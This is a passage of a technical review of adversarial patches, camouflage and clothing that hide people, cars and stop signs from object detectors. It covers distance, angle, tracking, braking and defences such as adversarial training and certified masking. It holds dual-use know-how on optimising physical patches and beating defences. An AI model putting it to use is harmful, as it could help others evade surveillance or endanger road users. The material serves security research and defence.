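TV(P) = Σ √( (p_{u,v} − p_{u+1,v})² + (p_{u,v} − p_{u,v+1})² )

In a checkerboard of single black and white pixels, every pixel away from the patch's edges adds about 1.41 to the penalty. If the left half of the patch is black and the right half is white, only the pixels along the line where the halves meet add to it. The penalty therefore favours broad areas of colour, which survive printing and blurring better.

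Woo and Lee varied the weight of this penalty for the OFF patch, using weather training. The table gives the AORR (digital, white-box, detection).

| Weight of the TV penalty | AORR | AORR, weather test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.18 | 36.76 |
| 1 | 80.79 | 71.32 |
| 2.5 | 79.37 | 71.80 |
| 4 | 76.23 | 69.17 |
| 5.5 | 72.54 | 66.72 |
| 20 | 53.52 | 56.26 |
| 40 | 47.19 | 53.23 |

A moderate penalty on fine detail more than doubled the patches' effect, even though they were never printed. One likely reason is that the software shrinks the patch to fit the car in each photograph, which already destroys fine detail, and the penalty keeps the optimisation from relying on it. If the penalty is weighted too heavily, the pattern loses the contrasts that disturb the detector.

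At a weight of 40, the strips were almost a single colour but still lowered objectness by about half. The random control for the same layout lowered it by 21%, and by 11% in the weather test. Nearly plain strips around a car can therefore lower YOLOv3's objectness scores far more than a random pattern does, so a plain-coloured control would have been a stricter test of the optimised OFF patch.

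## Distance, viewing angle and motion

A printed patch keeps its size and its place on the object, but its image can shrink, tilt, blur or be hidden behind something else as the camera or the object moves. A video camera also captures many frames a second, and a single frame in which the patch fails may be enough for the detector to find the person or sign.

### What movement does to the image

For a camera with a focal length of f pixels, a flat patch w metres wide that faces the camera from D metres away spans

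f · w / D

pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a patch half a metre wide spans 50 pixels at 10 metres and 10 pixels at 50 metres. In a detector with tokens of 16 by 16 pixels, such as YOLOS, the nearer patch has the area of almost ten tokens. The farther one fills at most 39% of a single token. Many detectors also shrink the image first. Reducing it from 1,920 to 640 pixels across leaves the farther patch about three pixels wide.

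A patch smaller than a token can still change that token, so an attack doesn't necessarily fail when the patch appears less than 16 pixels wide. Distance also shrinks the object at the same rate as the patch, leaving the detector with less evidence for the object. Only tests can show whether distance weakens the attack or object detection more.

Turning a patch away from the camera by an angle θ multiplies its apparent width by cos θ. At 60 degrees it is half as wide, and at 90 degrees it disappears. Motion during the exposure smears the pattern. A car crossing the view at 10 metres per second moves 20 centimetres during an exposure of a fiftieth of a second. At a distance of 10 metres, that is 20 pixels, or two fifths of the width of the half-metre patch. Driving straight towards a patch causes much less blur, because the patch mostly grows in the image instead of moving sideways. Arms,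 other people and the edge of the frame can also hide part of the pattern, especially at close range.

*Robust Adversarial Patch for Object Detection Using Self-Similarity for Multiscale Attacks* (2026) presents a patch intended to work at both short and long range, using a pattern that resembles itself at different scales. Presumably the coarse pattern remains visible when distance blurs the fine detail, and a close-up of one part still contains a working pattern. The optimisation also simulates blur. The researchers tested the patch in simulated and physical scenes under varying lighting, motion and angle and describe it as robust, but the abstract doesn't give success rates or name the detectors.

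### Tests by altitude

Drone images make size easy to study because the camera looks straight down and the height sets the scale. *Adversarial Patch Attack on Multi-Scale Object Detection for UAV Remote Sensing Images* (2022) used a small commercial drone at heights of 25 to 120 metres. During optimisation, the researchers rescaled the patch to match the height of each photograph. The table gives the percentage of objects with a printed patch that the detectors missed (physical, white-box, detection). The paper labels these figures as percentages, but values such as 0.73 are almost certainly fractions.

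| Height | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|
| 25–40 m | 45 | 44 |
| 45–60 m | 73 | 50 |
| 65–80 m | 60 | 50 |
| 85–100 m | 24 | 9 |
| 105–120 m | 12 | 0 |

The digital tests did not show this collapse. At 105 to 120 metres and a confidence threshold of 0.5, pasted patches hid 87% of objects from one detector and 82% from the other. At a threshold of 0.1, which makes hiding hardest, the rates were 80% and 29%. Rescaling a pasted patch simulates height poorly because it leaves out the losses from printing, haze and the camera.

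The printed patches were also less effective at heights of 25 to 40 metres than at 45 to 60 metres. At the lower heights, the camera records more detail of the object around the patch, which may help the detector.

#### DETR at three heights

*EVD4UAV* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2024) included a detection transformer in a similar but purely digital test. Its benchmark has 6,284 drone photographs taken from heights of 50, 70 and 90 metres. The researchers digitally pasted a patch onto the roof of every vehicle, with sides of 50, 40 and 30 pixels at the three heights. A real patch that spans 50 pixels at 50 metres would span about 36 pixels at 70 metres and 28 at 90, so the test slightly favours the patch at the two greater heights.

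The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and all results are digital. The patch made on YOLOv8 was transferred to DETR, and the patches in the last three rows are white-box attacks.

| Target and patch | 50 m | 70 m | 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, no patch | 95.24 | 93.14 | 91.45 |
| DETR, random noise | 93.82 | 91.69 | 90.07 |
| DETR, patch made on YOLOv8 | 31.27 | 53.86 | 86.23 |
| DETR, patch made on DETR | 50.69 | 73.94 | 87.49 |
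| Faster R-CNN, patch made on Faster R-CNN | 17.46 | 28.95 | 51.10 |
| YOLOv8, patch made on YOLOv8 | 33.67 | 10.04 | 74.53 |

All the attacks were much weaker at a height of 90 metres than at 70. At 90 metres, DETR lost only four points to its own patch, and random noise accounts for more than one of them. But DETR is probably less robust than this small loss suggests. The patch made on YOLOv8 did more damage to DETR than DETR's own patch at every height, so the optimisation on DETR must have gone badly, as it did for RT-DETR in the comparison by Bayer and colleagues.

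Sun and colleagues then shrank the finished YOLOv8 patch. At 50 metres, reducing it from 50 to 40 pixels raised DETR's score from 31.27 to 93.49, nearly the clean score, but at 70 metres a 40-pixel patch had reduced the score to 53.86. Pixel count therefore can't be the whole explanation. The share of the vehicle that the patch covers also matters, and 40 pixels cover more of a vehicle at 70 metres than at 50. Because they didn't optimise the smaller patches again, the test shows how badly one pattern tolerates shrinking but doesn't establish how small a working patch can be.

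### Distance and angle at ground level

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured how much the view of a patch can differ from the one the attacker optimised it for. They printed patches for seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 pictures per object. The attack succeeded if a ViT classifier chose the attacker's target class (physical, white-box, classification).

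They compared these photographs with two simulations. The usual simulation warps the patch to match the view and pastes it on as a flat overlay. Their own reconstructs the scene in three dimensions from ordinary photographs and then attaches the patch to the object's surface. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Distance | Angle | Photographs | Flat overlay | 3-D reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
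| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57 | 50.02 | 58.55 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22 | 57.66 | 31.71 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19 | 59.85 | 0.00 |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71 | 44.47 | 63.74 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96 | 47.19 | 53.40 |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89 | 55.60 | 61.63 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70 | 13.89 | 42.17 |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24 | 8.33 | 34.79 |

At close range, the attack almost never worked from oblique angles, although the flat overlay predicted a 60% success rate. Between one and three metres, the same angles gave the highest success rate of all. Angle alone can't explain this difference, and the groups may contain different mixtures of objects.

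Yuan and Zhang report 99.30% agreement between their reconstruction and the photographs. That figure compares only the overall average success rates, 45.96% and 45.26%, in which errors in opposite directions cancel. Beyond three metres, the reconstruction overestimated success by 15 to 17 percentage points.

The reconstruction let Yuan and Zhang test two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, on thousands of views per scene. For each detector, they subtracted the miss rate without the patch from the miss rate with it. On both detectors, this difference shrank as the view moved away from the original one, and it shrank faster in driving scenes than in scenes filmed around a single object (digital, detection). The two detectors were sensitive to different changes of view. Yuan and Zhang suggest that RT-DETR relies more on context, but they didn't test this.

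The range of views over which a patch works depends heavily on how the attacker optimises it. In one set of rendered classification tests, patches optimised without random transformations hardly worked outside the original view. Adding random changes of perspective, scale and position during optimisation greatly widened the range, while adding only blur, noise and compression barely helped.

#### Patches on people

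Tests on people cover a narrower range than their conclusions suggest. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested patches worn by volunteers, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. The attack was strongest at 1 to 1.5 metres. The paper calls these distances moderate and cites the result as evidence of robustness, but most surveillance cameras are much farther away. With 20 trials, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

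*AdvSerial* (2026) has a more realistic design, with cameras 3 metres high indoors and 5 metres outdoors. Cameras at these heights look down steeply at nearby people, which foreshortens a patch on the chest. The outdoor tests varied distance and covered a full circle of viewing angles. The paper uses the usual IoU minimum of 0.5, so an attack can count as successful even when a box covers part of the person.

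Long-distance tests also need a control at every distance. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), the objectness scores of cut-out figures fell with distance even when the figures had a random patch or no patch. The extra effect of the optimised patches also tended to shrink. A detector may therefore miss more patched figures at long range even though the patch has less effect. The optimised patches still had some effect at extreme viewing angles, despite the distortion and smaller visible area.

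### Covering the whole object

Camouflage on every visible surface avoids the main weakness of a flat patch, since some of the pattern faces the camera from any side. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage Through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) optimised such a texture for a car on YOLOv3, using 20,000 images from the driving simulator CARLA. They then viewed the car from every two degrees around it, at eight camera elevations. The table gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 (digital, white-box, detection) for their texture and for FCA, the earlier full-coverage method.

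| Camera elevation | Normal car | FCA | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.57 | 93.37 | 12.53 |
| 5° | 99.23 | 73.48 | 2.51 |
| 15° | 98.23 | 65.75 | 0.00 |
| 30° | 96.24 | 39.78 | 0.00 |
| 60° | 45.30 | 3.31 | 0.00 |

Camouflage is weakest at ground level, where the tyres and other uncovered parts are in view. FCA barely worked there. At an elevation of 60 degrees, the detector had trouble detecting the car even without camouflage, so part of the low score isn't due to the camouflage.

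Two changes to the optimisation account for the improvement. A distant car occupies few pixels, so each rendered image updates only scattered points of the texture. Liang and colleagues copy each point's gradient to its unsampled neighbours, which keeps the pattern continuous. They also remove the overlap and conflict between gradients from different views, much as JMOF does for gradients from different detectors. With neither change, the average AP was 11.75. Copying gradients alone lowered it to 3.45, removing overlap and conflict alone to 8.63, and both together to 2.16. At distances from 5 to 15 metres, the full method kept AP below 4.

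The texture also transferred to transformers, reducing DETR's AP from 97.56 to 6.28 and that of a detector with a PVT backbone from 90.36 to 28.25 (digital, transferred, detection). DETR's final AP was lower than Faster R-CNN's, which was 14.57. The resistance DETR showed in other tests to patches from convolutional detectors therefore doesn't extend to a pattern that covers most of the object.

Liang and colleagues state that flat patches work only from certain viewpoints, but they didn't include one in the comparison. Their test therefore shows what full coverage can achieve, but not how much effectiveness a flat patch loses because of its geometry. In the physical test, they covered 1:24 scale model cars. The camouflage was again weaker at low elevations, and AP fell with distance, probably in part because cars that look smaller are harder to detect even without camouflage.

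For drones, *Fully Covered Adversarial Camouflage Against Remote Sensing Detection* (2025) simulates light, surface reflection and haze, and trains on a series of distances. The method also aims to keep the effect consistent from frame to frame. The abstract gives a "temporal attack success rate" of 84.5%, but it doesn't define the measure or name the detectors, so the figure can't be compared with ordinary success rates.

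### From frames to an encounter

Suppose a patch hides a person in 60% of frames. If the frames were independent, the probability that it hides the person in five consecutive frames would be 0.6⁵, or about 0.078. Neighbouring frames are correlated, however, because they have nearly the same distance, angle and light. If a hidden frame is followed by another hidden frame 90% of the time, the probability rises to 0.6 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.39. With perfect correlation, it would be 0.6.

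The definition of success makes an even larger difference. Three seconds of video at 20 frames per second contain 60 frames. If the frames are independent, the same patch has about an 89% chance of briefly interrupting detection by hiding the person for at least five frames in a row, but practically no chance of hiding them in all 60.

Many systems follow objects with a tracker, which links detections across frames and bridges short gaps. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) describes trackers that keep an object for R frames after its detections stop, so hiding the object from such a tracker requires at least R missed frames in a row. The paper's attack instead pulls the tracked box away from the object, and it needed only two or three consecutive frames on average (digital, white-box, tracking). The tracker can then carry this error into later frames.

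Covering part of the object isn't enough to cause this. *PapMOT* (2025), which attacks trackers with printed patches, found that the tracker kept following the same target steadily when the patch was plain white, plain black or an ordinary picture.

Cao and colleagues fixed a patch on a sheet of A4 paper to a pedestrian's chest and filmed from a car as it approached from 20 metres. With blank paper, the detector found the pedestrian with a confidence above 0.9. They compared patches by the longest continuous period, in frames and seconds, in which the detector missed the pedestrian. This measure is more useful than an average over frames, though it also matters whether the gap comes while the car still has room to brake. The pedestrian stood still and faced the camera, so the test didn't include turning or walking.

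### Stop signs and braking distance

A driving simulation shows that a detection rate averaged over frames can be a poor guide to how a car will behave. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed full-size stop signs with attacks from earlier studies and filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away. They divided this distance into nine ranges and measured the detection rate in each. They then simulated a car whose detector missed the sign at random according to these rates, while its tracker, planner and brakes ran as usual.

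The attacks had average success rates of 5.2% to 71.2%, depending on the attack and detector. None made the car run the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, in ten runs per speed, because the tracker always registered the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance. Under one attack, for example, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, and a car at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to stop.

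The highest success rate, from the older sticker attack RP2 on YOLOv2, is also misleading. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the detector found the sign (physical, white-box, detection).

| Distance | Ordinary sign | Sign with RP2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100 | 58.2 |
| 5–10 m | 100 | 90.0 |
| 10–15 m | 71.3 | 76.2 |
| 15–20 m | 31.3 | 34.6 |
| 20–25 m | 0 | 0.1 |
| 25–45 m (four ranges) | 0 | 0 |

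The detector missed the altered sign 71.2% of the time and the ordinary sign 66.4% of the time, averaged over all nine ranges. The attack therefore raised the miss rate by only about five percentage points, and between 10 and 20 metres the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attack, optimising it for the sizes at which a sign appears during an approach and accounting for the car's braking. This raised the rate of stop-sign violations by around 70%, so the original failure was a limit of those attacks rather than of patches in general. Dropping detections independently may also have made the simulation too easy for the tracker, because real misses tend to come in runs.

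### Commercial traffic-sign readers

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed consistent success against a commercial sign-recognition system in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether such results hold across products by driving four recent car models past printed stop and speed-limit signs. They used three attacks, each generated separately on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.

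In physical tests of transferred attacks on sign recognition, 2 of the 30 combinations worked. Both involved stop signs and the same car, and both worked in all three runs. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with the 51.6% average that the original studies reported for transfer between research models.

The researchers found that three of the four cars remember signs. After a sign had been in view for one second and then out of sight for a minute, these cars still displayed it at the right place. To hide a sign from such a car, the attack has to work at every moment when the system could register it. With the approach divided into n ranges, Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate the success of the whole attack as

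∏ᵢ fᵢ^(d / (n·v·t))

where fᵢ is the share of hidden frames in range i, d the distance over which the detector normally finds the sign, v the car's speed and t the time the system needs to memorise it. Suppose the attack hides the sign in 80% of frames in every range, d is 30 metres and the car drives at 30 miles per hour. If memorising takes a second, the estimate is 61%. If it takes half a second, the estimate is 37%, and at a twentieth of a second it is below 0.01%. The researchers averaged over this whole span of times, so their results depend heavily on a quantity they didn't know precisely. The formula also treats successive moments as independent.

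The table compares the average over frames with this estimate for printed stop signs at 0 to 30 metres. The transfer columns are averages over six detectors.

| Attack | White-box, frames | White-box, approach | Transferred, frames | Transferred, approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

An attack that hides a sign can fail because it works poorly in one distance range. FTE hid the sign in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres but only 3.1% at 15 to 20 metres. Making a false sign appear is easier in this respect, because one success is enough. SIB's version of that attack had an estimated success rate of 87.6% in the white-box setting and 64.2% when transferred.

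But memory probably doesn't explain most of the failures on real cars. All six attacks failed on the one car that showed no such memory, and the only car they fooled has it. Poor transfer is at least as likely a cause. The cars also drove at only 5 miles per hour for safety, so their systems had about seven times as long to register the sign as they would have at 35 miles per hour.

### Transformers in moving scenes

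The transfer test used printed signs at different distances, and its six detectors include YOLOS, which is ViT-based, and DETR, a detection transformer. But the published averages combine these two with the four convolutional models. *AngleRoCL* (2025) includes RT-DETR in digital and physical tests of viewing angle, and Yuan and Zhang tested RT-DETR on rendered views of static scenes. The LQA video test used two detection transformers but gave no success rate.

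A search found no test of a transformer detector connected to a tracker and a driving system that reacted to its output. The conclusion that hiding attacks rarely keep an object hidden throughout a vehicle's approach is therefore inferred from convolutional detectors and from commercial systems whose designs are secret. A transformer could be more or less vulnerable, since attention might spread a distant patch's influence or help the detector ignore the patch.

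Many of the failures occur because attackers optimise patches for one view, for the wrong range of sizes or for an average over frames. Better optimisation has already recovered part of the lost effectiveness. Other limits are physical. A camera can't record detail finer than its pixels, and a patch on the far side of an object can't affect the image unless its reflection is visible. Within these physical limits, no experiment has established a distance or angle beyond which every patch must fail. To keep a car from braking in time, a patch only has to work from the point where the detector could first find the object until the car is too close to stop.

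## Defences for transformer detectors

Developers can try to stop a patch attack by training the detector on attacked images, removing the patch before the detector processes the image, or limiting how much attention one token can receive. Certified defences offer a proof that no patch up to a given size can hide a particular object.

Many defences stop existing patches but fail against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and optimises against it. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested printed shirts and trousers against a Faster R-CNN that had undergone ordinary adversarial training, on faint full-image perturbations. Clothes optimised on an undefended Faster R-CNN hid the wearer from this detector in 5.5% of video frames (physical, transferred, detection), compared with 76.6% for clothes optimised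 on the defended detector itself (physical, white-box, detection).

### Training on patches

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation δ that an attacker could choose within set limits:

min_θ E[ max_δ L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, build δ from two parts, a patch on some of the objects and a faint perturbation of the whole image. The name stands for patch-based composite adversarial training. For Faster R-CNN, each training step works as follows:

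1. Each object has a 50% chance of receiving a patch. The method picks a random position in the object's box and marks out a square there, with sides 0.28 times the box's diagonal.
2. It divides the square into 64 smaller squares and keeps the 32 where the loss responds most strongly to the pixels.
3. It changes the pixels in those 32 squares by up to 64/255 and every pixel in the image by up to 4/255, in the direction that raises the loss.
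4. It updates the detector's weights to lower the loss on the altered image.

The position is random because a detector could otherwise learn to locate objects by their patches. The 32 small squares cover about 12% of a box of 100 by 250 pixels and are much fainter than a printed patch.

The table shows AP for "person" at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on Faster R-CNN. AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover a person's clothes with a pattern, so unlike Thys and colleagues' AdvPatch, they aren't strictly patches. All the attacks are digital, white-box and adaptive.

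| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and full-image perturbation | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on patches alone didn't help. Adding the full-image perturbation made the detector much more robust to AdvPatch, but left it less robust to the clothing than ordinary adversarial training did. The choice of small squares closed that gap. When Li and colleagues chose the 32 squares at random, AP fell to 59.0 under AdvPatch and 14.2 under AdvTexture.

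#### Cost and clean accuracy

Training Faster R-CNN on eight NVIDIA 3090 GPUs took 44 hours with PBCAT and 34 with ordinary adversarial training. FCOS, a single-stage convolutional detector, took 38 and 26 hours respectively, and DN-DETR, a detection transformer, took 48 and 32. PBCAT saves time by computing the gradients for the perturbation and the weights in a single pass.

These hours exclude pre-training the backbone on attacked images, which Li and colleagues consider essential. They used an existing backbone and left out YOLO detectors because nobody had published a suitable backbone for them. A developer applying PBCAT to a ViT-based detector would presumably need an adversarially trained vision transformer.

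Faster R-CNN lost little accuracy on clean images. Its AP fell from 96.2 to 95.4 on the INRIA photographs and rose from 86.4 to 92.5 on computer-generated scenes. The study gives no clean scores for FCOS or DN-DETR, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a detection transformer loses on clean images.

#### Results on FCOS and DN-DETR

For these two detectors, Li and colleagues used smaller and fainter training patches, which changed pixel values by at most 32/255. The table gives detection AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the attacks are digital and white-box. PGDPatch makes a separate patch for every object in the COCO images.

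| Detector | Training | PGDPatch | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Standard | 17.6 | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | Ordinary adversarial training | 26.7 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 27.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | Standard | 7.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary adversarial training | 32.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 32.7 | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

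Under AdvPatch, FCOS has an AP of 58.0 with PBCAT, 53.9 with no defence and 29.9 with ordinary adversarial training, which made the detector easier to fool with this patch.

DN-DETR gained far more from the defence. Without one, AdvPatch reduced its AP to 2.4, well below the scores of the two convolutional detectors. L-DETR and YOLOS held up well in the earlier black-box tests, but the DN-DETR result suggests that such robustness may not hold against an attacker with access to the model's gradients.

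PBCAT's benefit for DN-DETR also depends on the attack. PBCAT was less than a point better than ordinary adversarial training under PGDPatch, and AdvTexture still reduced AP to 16.8. Li and colleagues attacked DN-DETR through its predictions, without adding a loss on the attention logits. Such a loss strengthened the attack on every DETR model that Lovisotto and colleagues tested, so 56.3 may overstate DN-DETR's robustness to patches.

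Transfer was also tested between the three PBCAT-trained detectors. Patches made on Faster R-CNN left DN-DETR with an AP of 69.2, and patches made on FCOS left it with 59.9, close to the white-box result. The table doesn't label its rows and columns clearly, but this reading fits the accompanying text.

The physical evidence covers only Faster R-CNN. In four existing videos of people in adversarial clothes, the PBCAT-trained detector found the wearer in most frames. The study gives no detection rate, and nobody had optimised the clothes against a PBCAT-trained detector.

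An attacker can also respond to each round of training with a new patch. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes several such rounds on YOLOv10, a convolutional detector. Later patches did more damage than the first ones, and retraining restored only part of the detector's performance.

### Jacobian regularisation

Co, Martinez Rego and Lupu (2021), in *Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, make the model less sensitive to changes in its input without training it on attacked images. This defence is unrelated to the JMR attack, despite the similar name.

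When the input x changes by a small amount δ, the outputs change by roughly J(x)δ, where J(x) is the Jacobian matrix. The developer therefore adds a penalty on large derivatives to the training loss:

L = L_train + (λ/2) · mean of ‖J(x)‖²

Here ‖J(x)‖² is the sum of the squares of all the derivatives, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Co and colleagues tested this digitally on LeNet, a small image classifier, with handwritten digits. A single full-image perturbation, with changes of up to 20% of the brightness range, made the ordinary model misclassify 85.9% of images. The penalty reduced this rate to 20.5% and barely changed the error on clean images. Adversarial training on such perturbations reduced the rate to 27.5% but doubled the clean error.

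These results are weak evidence about patches, which the study didn't test. The approximation J(x)δ holds only for small changes, whereas a patch can turn a black pixel white. The gradient through the attention weights is also usually small already, so the penalty has little to reduce there and may not fix the weakness in dot-product attention.

### Finding and removing the patch

Removal methods filter the image before it reaches the detector. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) suppresses areas where brightness changes sharply. Jedi detects areas with high entropy, meaning unusually varied pixel values, and fills in those areas. SAC and NAPGuard use neural networks trained to find patches.

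In Li and colleagues' adaptive tests on Faster R-CNN, Jedi raised AP under the AdvPatch attack from 37.3 to 64.4 and SAC raised it to 57.1, but LGS lowered it to 24.1. None of the four defences tested kept AP above 5 against the two clothing attacks.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues then optimised one outfit jointly against three versions of Faster R-CNN: the undefended detector, one with ordinary adversarial training, and one that limits the size of internal features. In physical tests, the printed outfit hid the wearer from each of the nine defended detectors in 64.8% to 98.4% of frames, depending on the detector. With SAC or NAPGuard, all four printed outfits had the same success rates as on the undefended detector, so these filters apparently removed nothing that the attacks depended on. SAC can also hide people by mistake. In a digital test with a random clothing pattern, it lowered AP from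 88.5 to 48.5.

Jedi had the highest AP of the nine defences in the digital test of the jointly optimised outfit, but four others did better against the printed version. This counts against Li and colleagues' argument that digital tests are enough to judge a defence because printing weakens attacks.

#### Wavelets and adversarial training together

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) combines removal with ordinary adversarial training. Its Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD) uses a wavelet transform to measure how strongly brightness varies at several scales, then blurs areas where the variation exceeds a threshold. At the finest scale, it compares the pixels within two-by-two blocks. A block with 1 and 0 in its top row and 0 and 1 below has a diagonal coefficient of 1, far above the 0.17 threshold.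 If all four pixels are equal, every coefficient is zero.

The blurring handles strong patterns, while adversarial training is meant to handle patterns too faint to trigger the blurring. To justify this division, Zhang, Chang and colleagues prove that a perturbation that is small at every pixel has small wavelet coefficients. They then wrongly assume the converse, that a perturbation with small coefficients is small at every pixel. A large area of a single colour has coefficients of zero away from its edges, however much it differs from what it covers. Such patterns can affect detection, since nearly plain strips around cars lowered YOLOv3's scores in Woo and Lee's tests.

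Their adaptive attacks partly address this gap. One added the wavelet coefficients to the attacker's loss, and another restricted the patch to a narrow range of greys. The grey patch reduced Faster R-CNN's AP to 58.8 without adversarial training. When the detector was adversarially trained, the lowest AP under any adaptive AdvPatch attack was 88.0 (digital, white-box, detection).

The combined defence also kept AP at 70.1 under AdvTexture and 54.6 under AdvCaT. It thus did better than PBCAT on two of the three attacks and slightly worse on AdvCaT. The comparison is reasonable because ordinary adversarial training scored nearly the same in both studies. On clean COCO images, ASD lowered the adversarially trained detector's mAP from 37.4 to 34.9.

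The main tests used Faster R-CNN, FCOS and YOLOv8, all convolutional. The filter changes only the image, so a developer could also put it in front of a detection transformer. It might work well against a small patch in a corner, like Attention-Fool's, because blurring that area wouldn't damage any object. The physical tests used existing videos of adversarial clothes that nobody had optimised against ASD.

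### Limiting the attention that one token can draw

One way to keep a patch from capturing attention is to divide all logits by a number T, called the temperature, before softmax. *ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) lists a defence of this kind by Gu and colleagues. In the earlier example with 100 tokens, a patch that raises one logit by 9.2 captures 99% of the attention without this defence, 50% with T = 2, and 9% with T = 4. But an attacker who knows T can aim for a larger rise, and a high temperature also weakens the attention the model needs for its normal work.

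Mu and Wagner proposed robust self-attention for image classifiers in 2021. It masks outlying tokens, because attention averages the tokens' values and a single extreme value can dominate the mean. If nine tokens have the value 1 and a tenth has the value 91, the equally weighted mean is 10. Masking the tenth token would bring the mean back to 1.

Masking outlier tokens should help most when the patch produces extreme values. A patch could also use an ordinary value to draw attention away from the rest of the scene without looking like an outlier. The token for a small, distant person may be an outlier among hundreds of background tokens, so masking it could hide the person from the detector.

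Zhang, Hu and colleagues group robust self-attention with other filters for unusual features. Their test of one such filter, Feature Norm Clipping, on Faster R-CNN shows that larger patches are a further risk. The filter limits the length of the feature vectors in a convolutional network. With patches of the usual size, it kept AP above 53, compared with 37.3 for the undefended detector. When the patch's sides were 1.5 times as long, an adaptive attack completely removed this advantage (digital, white-box, detection).

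Another classifier defence, ARMRO, masks image squares that receive unusually high attention in the middle layers. AWR makes a similar change to the attacker's surrogate, so a patch optimised with AWR might depend less on the squares that ARMRO removes, but this would need a separate test.

#### Detecting an attack from changes in attention

ViTGuard detects adversarial images without changing the classifier. It hides random squares of the image and uses a separate network, a masked autoencoder, to fill them in from the rest. The classifier then processes both the original and the reconstructed image. If the attention maps or the class tokens differ between the two by more than a threshold, ViTGuard flags the original as an attack.

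Sun, Nwodo and colleagues tested ViTGuard against nine digital attacks, including Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool, on three sets of small images. They report that the better of the two comparisons separated attacked images from clean ones almost perfectly. In the main tests, the attacker didn't know about ViTGuard. Sun, Nwodo and colleagues also report that it withstood an adaptive attack. Three of the nine attacks were transferred, but these perturbed the whole image rather than adding a patch.

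All of these results are for image classification. A detector such as DETR has no class token, so only the attention comparison would carry over directly. False alarms would also matter more on video. Sun, Nwodo and colleagues set their thresholds to allow false alarms on 1% or 5% of clean images. At 20 frames per second, a 1% rate would average one false alarm every five seconds.

*STRAP-ViT* (2026) is a newer defence for vision transformers that separates out some of the tokens and applies random transformations.

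### Certified defences

A certificate covers every patch that meets the stated conditions, including adaptive and transferred ones. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) distinguishes certified recovery, which guarantees the correct label, from certified detection, which guarantees only a warning. For object detectors, *DetectorGuard* (2021) offers the weaker kind of guarantee, that the system will either find part of the object or raise an alert.

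*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) does not rely on alerts. It draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the image. For each line, it runs an ordinary detector twice, masking one side of the line and then the other. If the line doesn't cross the patch, one of the two masked images will not contain the patch. ObjectSeeker then combines the boxes and removes duplicates. With 30 lines in each direction, the detector has to process 120 masked images as well as the original, which is a heavy load for live video.

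To certify an object, the procedure checks every possible patch position. For each one, some patch-free image must yield a box m that satisfies

(0.6 · |m| − |m outside g|) / |g| > T

where g is the object's true box and |·| means area. The factor 0.6 allows for the possibility that ObjectSeeker discards m as a duplicate of a box that the attacker has manipulated. If g has an area of 100 and m has an area of 50, all inside g, the left side is 0.30. If 25 of those 50 lie outside g, it is only 0.05. The main tests set T to zero, so any overlap with the object is enough.

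The table gives both AP on clean images and certified recall, which is the percentage of all objects that no single square patch covering 1% of the image can hide. One detector, a Mask R-CNN with a Swin backbone, is ViT-based, while YOLOR is convolutional.

| Detector and dataset | AP, undefended | AP, ObjectSeeker | Certified, patch far away | Certified, patch close | Certified, patch on object |
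|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, PASCAL VOC | 93.9 | 92.6 | 68.0 | 55.2 | 22.5 |
| YOLOR, PASCAL VOC | 94.3 | 92.9 | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
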